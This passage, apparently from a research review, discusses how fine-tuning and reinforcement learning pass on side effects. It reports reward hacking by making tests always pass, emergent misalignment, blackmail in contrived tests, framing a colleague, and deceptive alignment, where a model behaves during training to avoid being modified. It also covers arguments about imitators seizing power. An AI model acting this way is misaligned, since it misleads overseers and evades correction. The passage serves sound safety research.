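Filtering can also fail because it examines only part of each response. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) studies reward hacking, where a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. GPT-4o-mini received programming problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program needed a special exception for the wrong case. When the researchers added an instruction that encouraged such exceptions, 28% of the model's responses contained one.

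To build a dataset with no hacks, researchers sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and used a judge model to remove any remaining hacks. They also inspected the data by hand and caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 demonstrations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these without the instruction that had encouraged hacking, and the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction in the training prompts, hacking decreased.

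The final programs were all honest, but each response also contained the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one response, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect expected results and then wrote a correct program. SFT trains a model on both the reasoning and the program. If a response has 200 tokens of reasoning and 30 of code, the reasoning contributes 87% of the terms in the loss.

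Training on honest responses full of talk about tests can increase hacking. Suppose a model considers a workaround in 10% of its responses and carries it out in half of those, so it hacks 5% of the time. The training might lead it to consider workarounds in 40% of responses and carry out a quarter of them, for a hacking rate of 10%. A model that already considers workarounds in 90% of its responses has little room to consider them more often, so it would mainly learn not to carry them out, and would hack less.

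This fits what happened when the researchers trained other models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before this training. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The researchers conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal, because it also appeared in models other than the teacher.

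The result is consistent with the theory of imitation, which guarantees a close match only with enough demonstrations. This case had only 146, and more training might reverse the effect.

One commenter suspected that filtering had selected problems that were hard to hack, leaving responses in which the model talked about hacking but could not easily do it. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this bias, since it often yields an honest solution even to a problem that is easy to hack. Several readers also proposed training on the programs alone. If hacking no longer increased, the reasoning would be responsible, and if it still did, the programs themselves would have to carry some signal. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable. Without it, the reasoning is the most likely cause but has not been confirmed.

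Their follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, adds that misbehavior increases strongly when prompts encourage it during data generation but not during training. Misbehavior decreases with a suitable change in the other direction, where the training prompts encourage it more than the generation prompts did.

### A case where deletion works

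In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that deleting examples can be very effective when they show the hack itself. In their task, a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file, so it can cheat by making the test always pass. A separate program checks whether the expression is correct, which identifies every hack exactly.

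The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been asked to cheat. The researchers kept only the 15,599 responses that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 190 of these (1.2%) had passed by cheating.

After SFT, the students almost never hacked, as expected, since their teacher rarely did. But when reinforcement learning later rewarded them for passing the test, several began to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 96% of its responses, although it did not learn to hack when trained with reinforcement learning without SFT first. Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked, even after training on the contaminated data.

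The researchers then deleted the hacks before SFT and repeated the rest of the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of problems correctly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

Two differences from the experiment with 146 honest solutions probably explain why deletion worked. The cheating was an explicit action that an exact check could find, and nobody had encouraged the teacher to think about cheating when it wrote the remaining responses. The students also came from different model families than the teacher, which makes subliminal transfer less likely.

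It is unclear whether the share or the number of bad examples matters. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking began latest with 5%, and in two of the models it also leveled off at a lower rate. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the share because the dataset size was constant. But the number of hacks also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Adding clean demonstrations while keeping the number of hacks fixed could separate them.

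### Filtering OLMo's assistant habits

Ordinary assistant habits are harder to remove. In 2026, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 demonstrations, a 1% sample of the model's official SFT data. They started from a version that had been through pretraining and *mid-training*, an intermediate stage with much mathematics, code and assistant-style text. They then chose seven behaviors that were more common after SFT:

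- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning toward liberal political answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, the researchers ranked the demonstrations by how much each seemed to contribute to it. The ranking methods included a judge model that read every demonstration, a probe for the behavior in the model's activations, and a gradient-based estimate of influence. The researchers then deleted the top 10% or 25% of demonstrations, retrained the model, and compared it with a model trained after the same number had been deleted at random.

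Deleting the documents that seemed most relevant to a behavior generally reduced it no more than deleting documents at random, except for refusal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the 10% that seemed most relevant did not make the model use such wording any less. When Rosser and Lee removed the markers for bold type from every document but kept the text, the model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

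A failure like this could mean that the ranking methods don't work, so they were tested on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the whole mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Deleting a random half of the data reduced this to 13.94%. Deleting the half that the judge model had ranked highest, which included 97% of the risky advice, reduced it to zero. Using the probe's ranking instead reduced it to 2.65%, and using the gradient method's ranking reduced it to 12.15%.

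This positive control shows that some of the methods can find a concentrated source of bad behavior. But the control is easier than the main problem, because half of its data were bad and all the bad examples concerned one subject. The methods might still miss influences spread thinly over thousands of unrelated documents.

In another experiment, Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems. Six of the seven behaviors still appeared, though bold type and validation of feelings were less prominent. The seventh, refusal, did not increase until they added the documents that seemed most relevant to it. Refusal therefore seems to depend on particular examples, while most of the other habits appear whenever SFT makes the model behave like an assistant.

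The earlier model already had many of these habits but often failed to act as an assistant at all. It gave a usable answer on these tests 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the researchers' SFT. When the researchers started its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in such texts, every behavior except refusal became more frequent, and some reached their post-SFT levels.

The model may also have seen similar examples earlier in training, since the mid-training data included a collection that OLMo's developers later reused for SFT. Rosser and Lee tested this by repeating the deletion for two behaviors on a version of the model from before mid-training. Deletion then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, which suggests that it failed in the main experiment partly because it came too late. Rosser and Lee think it more likely that SFT evokes an existing assistant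 persona, but they cannot rule out a weak signal spread across all the data.

### Swapping teachers for Gemini

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team encountered the same problem with Gemini in 2026. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash that persist after SFT. The model doubts that the year is really 2026, resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario, and expresses negative emotion when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. The researchers listed seven possible reasons why filtering works poorly:

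1. Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model extends them to more obvious forms.
2. The responses transmit the trait subliminally.
3. Some responses identify the assistant as Gemini, and the model adopts traits that it associated with Gemini in pretraining.
4. The model infers a persona from the responses as a whole, and that persona has the trait.
5. The prompts don't cover situations like the test, so the model falls back on tendencies from pretraining.
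6. The selection of prompts makes the model generalize strangely, whoever answers them.
7. Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

To narrow down the possible explanations, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of responses to them. One set came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, two came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and one was the original responses in the OLMo data, which other models had written. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's responses but not with the others. Since every run used the same prompts and the same pretrained model, neither the prompts nor pretraining alone can explain these two traits.

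Negative emotion, by contrast, decreased when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, and it depended little on which model had written the responses. Because the three traits behaved differently, the researchers doubt that a single "Gemini" persona accounts for them all.

They also regard the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initializations. Tang and colleagues' results weaken this argument a little, but the transfer they found between models with different initializations was usually small.

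The most informative runs changed the responses to only some of the prompts. For 734 of the 10,000, at least one of the two responses, Gemini's or OLMo's, mentioned a date. The researchers treated these prompts differently from the rest:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Yes |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | No |
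| Deleted | Gemini's | Yes |

The same pattern appeared for blackmail, with 540 prompts that led to role-play. In both cases, replacing the responses to 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the behavior, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

The loss function may explain the difference. If a model would express doubt about the date with a probability of 0.9, each replacement response that accepts the date has a log loss of 2.3, so training makes the model less likely to express doubt. Deleting the examples adds no such penalty, and the model's behavior on questions about dates then depends on how it generalizes from Gemini's other responses.

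The blackmail result is harder to interpret because almost every replacement the researchers tried changed the blackmail rate, including some that had nothing to do with role-play. Blackmail increased even when they used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts on which one of the models had refused, and OLMo's for the rest. Role-play may therefore be only one of many sources of blackmail. OLMo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its lack of blackmail is weak evidence about its inclinations.

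Google DeepMind's researchers say they don't know which examples, or which properties of the examples, allow the traits to survive filtering. They say the remaining data still teaches the model traits that filtering was meant to remove. They cannot tell whether this happens because the model infers a persona or, more simply, because it generalizes from milder instances of the behavior.

### Telling hidden signals from personas

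An experiment could distinguish hidden transmission from evoked personas by varying the wording of the data and the student model. The experimenters would build two teachers from the same pretrained model, one that doubts the date and one that doesn't, and have both answer the same prompts. They would delete every answer that mentions a date. An unrelated model would then paraphrase both sets of answers, preserving their content. Finally, the experimenters would take the teachers' pretrained model and one from another family, and train separate students from each on the original answers and on the paraphrases.

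The main comparison is how much more the doubting teacher's students doubt the date than the other teacher's students do. If the signal is hidden and specific to the model, this difference should be large only when students share the teachers' starting point and are trained on the original answers. Hadley and Gultepe note that paraphrasing destroyed the signal in earlier work on subliminal learning. If the students instead infer a persona from what the answers say, the difference should remain after paraphrasing and also appear in the other model family, provided that family learned similar associations in pretraining.

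Paraphrasing alone would not be enough, because it also removes style, which might reveal a persona. The students from the other family address this, since they could still pick up a persona from the style of the original answers. Mild examples that escaped the filter would also survive both changes. To distinguish their effect from that of a persona, the experimenters could make the filter stricter in stages and measure other traits that the persona should have. If the model generalizes from leftover examples, the doubt should appear without those other traits and fade as the filter improves.

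## Does reinforcement learning avoid these distortions?

Most of the side effects described so far appeared after imitation fine-tuning, but any kind of fine-tuning might have caused them. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the obvious comparison. In RL, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes each response more or less likely depending on its score.

### Memorizing and generalizing

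Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, made the best-known case for RL. After initial SFT, they trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B further with either SFT or RL, using equal compute. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 under the rule given in the test prompts. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It was trained with compass directions such as "north" and tested with relative ones such as "slightly left".

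The table shows results under the unseen rules, measured as the share of card problems solved and the share of correct steps in navigation.

| Task | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The collapse in navigation looks like the fixed-template failure in Sokoban, where varied prompts largely solved the problem without RL. But SFT also did worse when only the cards' appearance changed. Training on black suits with RL raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it from 23.6% to 13.7%. This comparison is harder to interpret because SFT had trouble learning the image version of the game even under the training conditions.

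RL's advantage also depended on the number of checking rounds and the amount of SFT beforehand. A checker told the model when an answer was wrong and let it try again. With ten rounds of checking, RL improved performance on the unseen card rule by 5.99 percentage points, but with one round the gain was only 0.48 points. Without the initial SFT, every RL run failed because the model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance on unseen rules.

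### What longer training changes

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some reported failures of SFT come from stopping training too early. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it scored higher than before training on both following instructions (68.9%, up from 64.2%) and graduate-level science questions (63.3%, up from 44.1%). Other models showed a similar dip and recovery, though not on every test. InternLM2.5-20B, for example, still followed instructions less well at the end of training than before it.

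The number of passes mattered more than the number of examples. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,560 examples led to a science score of 59.9%, while one pass through all 20,480 led to 46.8%.

The source of the solutions also made a large difference. When Ren and colleagues replaced the larger model's solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, training lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems from 37.5% to 20.4%. From the same starting point, training on short solutions by the larger Qwen model raised the score to 40.3%. They attribute the difference to quality, but the human solutions were probably also less like what the model would have written.

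The pretrained model's ability also mattered. The same data and training improved the 14-billion-parameter model broadly but helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model little or not at all. The smaller model kept producing long responses without reasoning any better. The larger model improved at programming and science after training only on an arithmetic puzzle, apparently because it had learned to check its work and try another approach when stuck.

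These results show that SFT can generalize well, but they don't directly contradict the card experiment. Ren and colleagues tested whether useful reasoning habits carried over to new subjects, whereas Chu and colleagues used the card experiment to test whether a model could drop a trained rule when the prompt gave a different one.

Training on long mathematical solutions also made all three models that the researchers tested for safety more likely to comply with harmful requests. Reasoning that justified compliance, for example as being "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of responses after training, up from 6.3% before. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning. None of the demonstrations concerned harmful requests, so longer SFT can strengthen both useful and harmful side effects.

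Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, using the same model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on general abilities were mixed. The comparison doesn't show that SFT is better in general, since total compute differed and the SFT model learned from solutions by a stronger model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the training data, and tries to close the gap in generalization by filtering them.

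### Why a model's own outputs change it less

RL may cause fewer side effects because it trains a model on responses the model was already likely to give. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by measuring forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with many settings. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT.

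They found that the amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point on the new task. Their measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one, and the average is over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$. The value is high if the fine-tuned model rarely gives responses that the original often gave.

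Suppose a question has two correct answers. The original model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 20%, and a wrong answer 20%. RL that accepts either correct answer might change these shares to 74%, 25% and 1%, a divergence of 0.43. If every demonstration uses the second answer, SFT might change them to 1%, 98% and 1%, a divergence of 2.74. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but SFT has also taught its model to avoid the first correct answer. Demonstrations that used the first answer three times as often as the second would have prevented this.

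Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and could answer with any digit that matched it in being even or odd. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognizing clothes, and SFT and RL followed the same curve. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers used SFT with the labels that solved the digit task with the smallest divergence, the network forgot less than it did with RL.

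Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL finds the successful policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. This reverses the order of the two models in the measure that best predicted forgetting. The reversed version penalizes new responses that the original model rarely gave, whereas the better predictor penalizes the loss of old ones. In the digit experiment, the reversed version explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, so the difference may not matter much in practice, but the theorem doesn't fully explain the empirical result.

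Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own responses and can push the model away from bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately and found that training on the model's own responses explains why RL causes less forgetting. One method sampled new responses from the model at each step and trained only on the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on the model's own successes. It preserved earlier abilities about as well as ordinary RL. Another method used other models' responses, including bad ones to avoid, and caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

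*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, but also reports that SFT on responses generated once, by the initial model, still caused severe forgetting. Generating new responses at the start of each pass reduced it. If the initial responses were all correct, the severe forgetting seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that keeping only a model's correct responses gives, of all the distributions that solve the task, the one closest to the model's own. Repeated training on a fixed sample may still move the model away from that distribution, as it memorizes particular responses.

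Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, try to bring this advantage to training on ordinary demonstrations. They adjust the loss and rewrite the training data to fit the model's own distribution, and report better generalization than with several methods that learn from fixed preference data.

Forgetting is only one kind of side effect, and the benchmarks in these studies wouldn't show whether a model had become hostile or deceptive. The divergence measure might still help explain emergent misalignment. GPT-4o would probably have written vulnerable code for a security class even before fine-tuning, so training on such examples should change it little. Writing the same code for a user who didn't ask for vulnerabilities is a much larger departure from its original behavior.

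### When the reward favors bad behavior

RL can produce broad misalignment when it rewards the wrong responses. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with RL on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at two ways to cheat, one of which was ending the program before the tests ran. After 24 training steps, the model cheated nearly every time.

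The researchers then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment across all the tests rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, including those in which the researchers had fixed the flaws that made cheating possible. A prompt that described cheating as acceptable also kept misalignment low, although the model still cheated. Similarly, SFT on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when there was a legitimate reason for the code.

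Wang and colleagues found the same problem without tests to cheat on. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. The models became increasingly misaligned, and their reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. The grader only scored the models' answers and gave them no bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to bring out, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. This is some of the best evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on imitation.

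The size of the effect varies. Versions of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary version, a difference that had not appeared with SFT. The starting model may matter more in RL because it generates the responses it is trained on. The models also became less coherent later in training, so Wang and colleagues had to test earlier versions. In a separate experiment, reward hacking on real programming tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

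Subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher's text either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used a misaligned teacher and let the student write its own answers to harmless prompts. As in DAgger, the student learned from feedback on its own behavior, but the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token the student chose. This transferred misalignment more strongly than SFT on the teacher's answers did. The prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher largely determined where it was strongest. Training a student on its own outputs therefore offers little protection if a misaligned model scores them.

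Training on a model's own outputs can reduce hidden problems without eliminating them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that were fine-tuned with an instruction excusing bad behavior and then tested with the same instruction. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on Qwen3-32B's. Training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

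### Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

RL may shape a finished assistant less than its place at the end of training suggests. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026, compares production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The tests covered moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals, awareness of being tested and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 real user prompts. The two versions of each model scored similarly throughout. The researchers conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, though they don't extend this to other model families.

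One reader suggested that Gemini's safety training with RL might be ineffective, and that the tests might miss the properties it does change. Another asked how the model scored after pretraining alone, because the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining without that score. A third asked whether "SFT" included training on outputs that a model had produced under special instructions.

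The effects of SFT also depend on the source of the responses. The team's teacher-swapping study found that Gemini's responses could pass on date confusion and blackmail. If earlier RL-trained models wrote some of the production SFT data, SFT could be passing on the effects of their RL.

Results from other models suggest that the effect of later training depends on the strength of its signal. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that SFT largely determined the values models expressed, and that later training on widely used preference datasets barely changed them. Preference data with a deliberately larger contrast in values did override the effects of SFT. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its production models. It suggests that updated RL and alignment training caused the decrease, but it could not identify a single root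 cause of the problem. The Gemini result may therefore reflect how Google DeepMind used RL more than a general limit on what RL can change.

### A fair comparison

To separate the effect of imitation from that of the data, an experimenter could start four runs from the same model, with the same prompts and grader:

1. SFT on another model's responses, all of which the grader accepts.
2. SFT on the model's own accepted responses, generated once before training.
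3. SFT on the model's own accepted responses, with new ones generated at every step.
4. RL with the grader's scores.

The experimenter would do this once with a grader that rewards sound advice and once with one that rewards harmful advice. The starting model would need to give both kinds occasionally, since RL can't reward a response that never appears. RL also uses compute to generate responses, while the first run is given them, so the two methods will have used different amounts of compute after the same number of examples. Saving copies of each model throughout training would allow comparisons at equal numbers of examples, equal total compute and equal performance on the trained task. The experimenter would then run a broad test such as EMERGE on each copy, along with tests of abilities the model had before this training.

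If learning from someone else's text causes the distortions, the first run should show far more of them than the other three, even when the advice is sound. If the imitation loss causes them, the first three runs should all do worse than the RL run. If the cause is what the training rewards, all four runs should become misaligned when the grader is harmful, and none should when it is sound.

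## Could an imitator acquire aims its demonstrators lacked?

The experiments described so far measured how fine-tuned models behave, and few tested whether a model pursues any lasting goal. Some researchers worry that imitation could produce such a goal. People plan, so a model that learns to imitate them may learn to plan too, and it could plan for something its demonstrators never wanted.

### A planner with a mistake in it

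In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) gives the argument in three steps:

1. A flexible model that favors simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, and that process involves planning.
2. The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It may therefore plan for ends that no demonstrator had. Such a planner would probably seek things that help with almost any end, such as resources, which could make it dangerous.

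Krueger gives the example of an imitator that mistakenly learns to plan without a time limit. Suppose a shop owner plans 12 months ahead. Ordinary trade earns 1 unit a month. The owner could instead spend 24 months taking over every competitor, earning nothing until the takeover is complete and 3 units a month afterwards. Over 12 months, trade earns 12 units and the takeover earns nothing. Over 50 years, trade earns 600 units and the takeover earns 1,728. An imitator that learned the owner's planning but not the 12-month limit would make the same choices as the owner when looking further ahead doesn't change the best choice, but it would attempt the takeover if it had the chance.

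Krueger is unsure how much this matters and lists several counterarguments. Mistakes in the imitation may be fairly harmless, for example, and developers could use only models that can't plan. The argument also applies to demonstrators other than people, as long as their decisions look like long-range planning.

The first step is open to doubt, since a model may be able to predict many decisions from patterns in earlier ones without planning. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) suggest that predicting people might require a process similar to human judgment, with its own motives. But they also expect that models trained with far more computation than they use when running will mostly consist of finely tuned rules of thumb. A few thousand demonstrations seem unlikely to teach a model to plan from scratch, so a fine-tuned model's ability to plan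 would come mostly from pretraining.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter defend imitation learning in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation. Since advanced imitators will probably imitate people well, Cohen and Hutter conclude that predicting this outcome requires an unusually careful argument.

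Their conclusion concerns only threats to human survival. A model can insult its users, sabotage their code or blackmail someone without posing such a threat, so none of the side effects found in fine-tuning experiments contradicts the conclusion.

One commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper accepted its conclusion but not its reasoning. The commenter argued that people may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, so history doesn't show what they would do with the power. The commenter thought imitators were probably safe because they would not be that powerful. Another reader replied that most people stop wanting more resources at some point, and that a good imitator would too.

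This objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, since many people who would seize power would still not want everyone dead. But even if very few demonstrators would accept extinction, a model that minimizes the log loss reproduces that small proportion. If one demonstrator in 100,000 would accept extinction, a perfect imitator sampled a million times would be expected to act like that person about ten times.

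### Would more data correct the planner?

In Cohen and Hutter's version of Krueger's argument, the imitator models some human actions as "achieve X optimally" because that is a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would". It then achieves X optimally, which involves taking over the world first. They reply that no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense. Even people who agonize over the wording of a paper for hours are easy to distinguish from a planner that would take over the world as a precaution. A model could treat people as optimal planners in a few contexts and as ordinary humans everywhere else, but this would be a cumbersome explanation of the whole dataset.

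This answers the restated argument well, but Krueger's original requires only that the model learn a process slightly different from the right one, not that any human action look optimal. Cohen and Hutter also consider a version closer to the original, though they don't attribute it to Krueger. They reply that an advanced learning algorithm will probably make a small change if it would explain the data better.

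Whether an imitator acquires an aim its demonstrators lacked depends on what the demonstrations cover. Suppose that describing the shop owner's 12-month limit takes 10 extra bits, and that the learner considers a rule half as probable for each additional bit. The unlimited planner then starts out 1,024 times as probable as the limited one. Now add a demonstration in which the owner has the money for a takeover but keeps trading. If the limited planner gives this choice a probability of 0.99 and the unlimited one 0.01, the demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the limited planner by 99. Two such demonstrations put it ahead by nearly ten to one. If the owner never had the money, even a million recordings of ordinary trade would leave the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the wrong planner.

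The commenter's distinction between ability and desire also applies to the demonstrators. Demonstrations in which people don't seize power would correct a power-seeking planner if those people could have seized it, but not if they never had the chance. Real data contain some evidence of restraint, since people often pass up smaller opportunities to gain power over others. How far a model extends that restraint to much larger opportunities depends on how it generalizes.

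So Cohen and Hutter's positive case depends on the imitator being accurate in situations nobody demonstrated, because no demonstrator has been in a position to take over the world. The log-loss guarantee doesn't ensure that accuracy, since it covers only the kinds of prompts in the data. Krueger had already rejected the assumption of near-perfect imitation in the discussion of his post, writing that he was concerned with systems people might actually build in the coming decades and didn't expect indistinguishable imitation to arrive in time.

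### An imitator that asks

There is a guarantee for unfamiliar situations, but it requires a different kind of imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that keeps several models of the demonstrator and trusts an action only as far as the most skeptical of them does. If $p_m(a)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to action $a$, the learner takes each action with probability $\min_m p_m(a)$ and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator:

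$$P(\text{ask}) = 1-\sum_a \min_m p_m(a)$$

In the library example, one model follows the membership rule and the other follows the language rule. When a member writes in English, both models give "Renewed" a probability of 0.99 and "Declined" 0.01. These add up to 1, so the learner never asks. When a member writes in French, the models disagree, and the minimum for each reply is 0.01. These add up to 0.02, so the learner asks a librarian 98% of the time.

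The learner uses only models that remain plausible given the data, and its initial models must include the demonstrator's true policy. Under these conditions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The learner also queries the demonstrator less and less often. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate models, it made an average of about 487 queries in 32,768 steps. None of the simulated clients left, though they were programmed to leave after clearly unsuitable recommendations.

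Ordinary SFT trains a single model, then deploys it with no demonstrator to consult. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that separating training from deployment in this way assumes that the situations the model faces will not change substantially.

Even if imitation alone is safe, an imitator may be a poor restraint on a model that later learns to maximize a reward. Developers commonly train a model with reinforcement learning while penalizing it for moving too far from an imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy.

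### Goal-seeking parts inside a predictor

Cohen and Hutter also answer arguments that the threat comes from a part of the imitator that pursues its own ends. They trace one of these arguments to Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. His original essay, *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), is about a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. He argues that such a machine still needs goals to decide how to think, what to learn and how to improve its own code, and that such a powerful search for answers is dangerous unless human values guide it.

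Cohen and Hutter adapt this to a part of an imitator that selects what the imitator attends to. Such a part might take over the world to get more computing power for its predictions. They reply that it would need to model how its choices affect the world outside the computer, although it has never observed such an effect. A model in which its choices affect only the current computation is simpler and fits its experience equally well. The part may contain a great deal of information about Earth without modeling Earth as something it can change.

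They also respond to a 2023 remark by Yudkowsky that a model able to simulate a person's reasoning about means and ends must itself be able to reason that way. They agree that the model may have this ability, but note that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A simulated person might work out which emails would get a factory built, but nothing happens unless something sends them. This reply is weaker for agents whose outputs are commands, because software does carry those out. Even then, the agent would have to output a dangerous plan instead of what its demonstrators would have done.

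Christiano argued in 2016 that an ideal predictor might be manipulated by civilizations in the worlds it considers. Such a predictor considers every simple world that could have produced its data. Some of these worlds might contain civilizations that guess someone is using such a predictor, deliberately produce matching data so that the predictor relies on them, and then insert a well-timed false prediction. Cohen and Hutter reply that if these civilizations choose their data from some set of important worlds, a simpler explanation is that the data came from that set directly, so the predictor could leave the civilizations out.

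Christiano defends the idea in comments on an earlier reply by Cohen, arguing that an advanced civilization could, with little effort, make its signals much easier to pick out than the recordings of an ordinary camera on Earth. Cohen objects that such a civilization can't know how anyone reads data from its world. The dispute isn't settled, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives the idea some credence, with many reservations. The argument has little bearing on SFT because it concerns a predictor that searches through all possible programs. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers it only possible that the argument applies to the systems people will build.

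### Pretending during training

More data can't correct a planner that deliberately gives the right answers during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this behavior *deceptive alignment* and illustrate it with a robot that goes to corner A or corner B in each of five rounds. Its developers want it to go to A, and in the first two rounds they will change its goal if it doesn't. The robot wants to reach B in as many rounds as possible. If it goes to B in the first round, it gets there only once, because the developers then change its goal. If it goes to A in the first two rounds and then to B, it gets there three times.

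They list three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The model has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
- It knows that training selects for a particular objective, and roughly what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end.

Cohen and Hutter note that the examples come from reinforcement learning. They doubt that an imitator would develop such beliefs, since a part of the model that exists to improve the current prediction doesn't need to represent a world that continues after it. SFT supports their doubt because the model's predictions don't change the next training example, so training never rewards planning across examples. But a language model could copy a long-term aim from the people and characters in its pretraining text, which also describes how developers train and deploy such models.

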